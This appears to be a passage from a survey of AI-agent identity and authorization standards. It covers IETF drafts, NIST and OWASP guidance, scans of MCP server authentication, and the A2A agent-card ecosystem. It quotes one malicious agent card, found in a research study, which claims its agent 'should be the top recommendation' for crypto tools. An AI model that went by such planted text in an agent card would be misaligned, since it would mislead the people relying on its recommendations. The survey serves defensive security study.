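The IETF's work on agent identity is still in draft. Its WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is standardising identities for running programs, and SPIFFE's names already fit its model. According to IETF notes from July 2026, the group hoped to finish its draft on credentials before the next meeting. It had done little recent work on its draft on proof tokens, which tie a program's key to a single message.

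*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies WIMSE, SPIFFE and OAuth to agents. It is an individual draft (version 03, July 2026) that expires on 7 January 2027. It calls the arrangement an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Every agent must have exactly one WIMSE identifier and credentials that expire, and the language model must never have access to the credentials. The draft calls static API keys an "antipattern" because they don't convey identity and usually last a long time. A user's click on "approve" in an agent's own window doesn't count as authorization until an authorization server has issued a matching grant.

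In April, Otsuka and colleagues criticised AIMS for unfinished security sections. The July version has a full authorization section, though its general security section mostly refers readers to the standards AIMS combines.

AIMS also recommends transaction tokens, which are defined in another IETF draft. The service that receives a request exchanges the access token for a short-lived one that is valid only for that transaction. A thief who finds the new token in a log can't use it for a larger payment. A related 2026 draft, Transaction Tokens for Agents, adds fields for the agent and the person it acts for. Prakash objects that this draft works only within one organisation's systems and doesn't narrow authority from one service to the next. The first exchange does narrow the original access token, so the objection about narrowing applies only to later steps.

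These drafts have many competitors. At a meeting of the IETF's OAuth group on 1 June, a participant reported that a search using Claude for drafts on agents and delegation had found 32 from the previous six months, which the minutes describe as an "overwhelming amount" (IETF, 2026). Seven of the 32 dealt with how to delegate.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization, which drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Otsuka and colleagues note that the concept paper names five focus areas but doesn't explain how to implement anything.

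OWASP, a software-security non-profit, publishes lists of common risks. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, includes insecure communication between agents and recommends mutual authentication, signed messages and protection against replay. The 2025 edition of its list for language-model applications includes "unbounded consumption", meaning use that runs up excessive costs or overloads a service. The list's remedies include rate limits, quotas, timeouts and a cap on queued actions.

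### Detailed rules for identity, no number for spawning

| Document | Status | Identity | Creation of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP authorization, 28 July 2026 | Published specification | Optional, with strict rules for OAuth | No limit |
| A2A 1.0, about March 2026 | Published specification | Optional login methods and card signatures | No limit |
| WIMSE credentials, July 2026 | IETF working-group draft | Formats that tie a key to a program | No limit |
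| AIMS, version 03, July 2026 | Individual IETF draft | One identifier per agent, with credentials that expire | No limit |
| Transaction tokens for agents, 2026 | IETF draft | Names the agent and the person it acts for | No limit |
| NIST concept paper, February 2026 | Request for comments | Five areas of focus | No limit |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, December 2025 | Guidance | Mutual authentication and signed messages | No number |
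| OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications, 2025 | Guidance | Not its main subject | Rate limits and quotas, but no number |
| AWS guidance on messages, undated | Vendor guidance | Signed messages | An alarm for a sudden rise in signing, but no number |

None of these documents sets a numerical limit on how many agents may exist or how fast they may appear. The closest are the depth limits of three that Prakash and Nelson suggest for their own protocols, but those don't cap how many sub-agents each agent may create.

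It makes sense to standardise identity but not spawn limits, because two companies must agree on a certificate format to read each other's certificates, but each can limit its own agents without consulting anyone. The right limit also depends on the job. Kasselman and colleagues leave policy out of their draft because it varies so much with the deployment and its risks, and they advise against standardising it there.

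A standard could still help without setting a numerical limit. It could define fields for an agent's parent, its level and the job it belongs to, so that a company receiving a request could apply its own limit. A2A tasks already have space for custom data, which could hold these fields. The fields would have to come from an issuer the receiver trusts.

### How many servers use authentication

According to Prakash, the security company Knostic scanned about 2,000 MCP servers in 2025 and found none with authentication. That finding is now out of date. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible servers, then sent each one the opening message of an MCP session. Of these, 7,973 answered correctly, and a manual check of 100 found one false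 positive.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, so the 40% figure overstates how much sensitive data is exposed. But one was a customer database that its owner had meant to keep internal, with more than 5,000 records that anyone could query.

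Servers that use OAuth can still implement it incorrectly. The researchers examined 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. In 96.6% of the servers, the flaws concerned the automatic registration of new clients, a feature that the current MCP specification keeps only for compatibility with older systems. The 119 are less than 5% of the OAuth servers in the study and aren't a random sample. They all accepted automatic registration, and strict company access controls blocked the tests on 316 others. OAuth servers in general may therefore be better protected.

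MCP also went through four versions between November 2024 and November 2025, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that these changes may explain some of the uneven practice.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) combined eleven sources, including code repositories and certificate records, and confirmed 640 MCP servers over four scans in July 2026. Of the 414 servers Padilla tested, 91.8% lacked OAuth, compared with 69.55% in the earlier study. The increase doesn't show that security worsened, because Padilla found servers in a different way and could test only some of them. Servers without OAuth may use fixed keys instead. Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 41.6% had disappeared by the fourth, about three days later, so any count of MCP servers goes out of date quickly.

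Public use of A2A is much smaller. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid agent cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. The search couldn't detect agents on private networks, which may be where most companies use A2A.

Two reviewers classed 282 of the cards as harmless, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card stated that its agent, Einstein, "should be the top recommendation" for certain kinds of crypto tool. Signing the card wouldn't have prevented this claim. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also had language models judge the cards. GPT-5.5's judgments matched the reviewers' most closely. It flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards, but also 14 harmless ones.

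Evidence of adoption inside companies comes from surveys. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Internet scans can't measure spawn limits, because the limits are inside the harness.

### Who should vouch for an agent

If another firm supplies the search agent for the market report, the user's company needs someone to confirm which firm the agent belongs to. There are four main proposals for who should do this.

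The first is the firm's own identity system. In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues want companies to extend the systems they already use for staff and software, because building separate ones duplicates work and produces products that don't work together. Lombardo's *Assembly Required* describes two decades of tested tools for this purpose. Uber, Stripe and Netflix already run SPIFFE in production, according to Prakash. Some of the draft's authors work for companies that sell identity systems, such as Okta and Ping Identity, so they have a commercial interest in this approach. Its main drawback is that each organisation needs an authorization server and an agreement with every partner. The draft includes a way to exchange one organisation's token for another's, but the second organisation still has to trust the first, so the approach suits business partners better than strangers.

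Domain names avoid the need for prior agreements. Whoever controls a web domain publishes keys for the agents under it, and anyone can look them up. Prakash's protocol does this for long-lived agents, and a web address is now the preferred way for MCP clients to identify themselves. Certificates for domains are cheap or free. But a domain shows only who controls it. An attacker can register a new one cheaply, or break into a legitimate one and inherit the trust it has built up, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues warn.

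Subramanian and Sengupta favour decentralized identifiers with verifiable credentials because they doubt that anyone can manage agent identities centrally at scale. With these credentials, an agent could also reveal only the facts a service needs. The approach requires additional software and doesn't settle which issuers to trust. Adoption is limited. Prakash notes that the payments company Block abandoned its project in late 2024 because people found the digital wallets hard to use, but acknowledges that this obstacle doesn't affect software agents.

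A central registry would give everyone one place to look up and revoke agents. It is also the only one of the four options that could count agents across companies, if services refused unregistered ones. Two IETF drafts propose something similar. The Agent Name Service would work like the internet's directory of domain names, and the Agent Identity Registry System would join several registries together and tie identities to secure hardware. A2A has no standard registry, so Ghumare expects companies with many agents to build or buy their own index. The main drawback is that an outage, a break-in or a bad decision at the registry could affect everyone.

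A company could combine these methods by using its own system internally and its domain name to vouch for agents that deal with outsiders. This seems the most practical choice for now because it needs no new authority. It doesn't count agents across companies, but a spending account for each outside firm still limits the cost.

### Privacy, gatekeepers and small developers

If every search request named the user, the search provider could work out which markets the company was studying. Kasselman and colleagues recommend putting as little personal information as possible in tokens. One option is an opaque token, which reveals nothing until the service queries the issuer. This limits what the service can see about the user, but the issuer then learns which services the agent uses. Their draft also requires detailed logs of each agent, the person it acted for and what it did. An operator can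 follow both rules by keeping the logs itself and giving outsiders only the information they need.

Subramanian and Sengupta propose credentials that a service can't link from one visit to the next. This means the service can't tell whether a hundred visits came from one agent or a hundred, so it can't count agents or exclude one that misbehaves. A limited supply of anonymous tokens, as in *Clear Human Web*, is a compromise, but someone still has to decide who receives them.

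Whoever decides who may vouch for agents has power over who may run one. If websites admitted only agents with credentials from a few large companies, those companies could exclude competitors or charge for entry. Otsuka and colleagues list a "two-tiered web" among the risks of the OpenID Foundation's proposals. Supporters of decentralized designs respond that many issuers should be able to vouch for agents and that each service should choose which to accept. AGNTCY likewise aims to let other systems verify an agent "without a shared central issuer". This reduces the danger, but most services may still accept the same few issuers to save effort.

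The power to revoke has the same problem, because an authority that can stop a runaway tree of agents can also shut down a lawful business. A registry that can revoke anyone's agents would therefore need published rules and a way to appeal. A company that revokes only its own agents poses little danger to others.

Small developers may find all of this too much work. The flaws in all 119 OAuth servers suggest that even developers who try to follow the rules often make mistakes, and a hobbyist won't maintain an authorization server for a tool online for three days. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a June draft, addresses this by having agents sign their own requests. A service can check the signature and decide on access from the agent's identity alone, without other infrastructure, and each side can adopt the method on its own schedule.

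Hosting companies could also provide authentication. Padilla points out that popular hosting platforms give a new server a public address without requiring authentication. If they turned on a login by default, developers would get basic protection without having to build it. But this would also give the platforms more control over who can run an agent, so developers should be able to replace the default with their own issuer.
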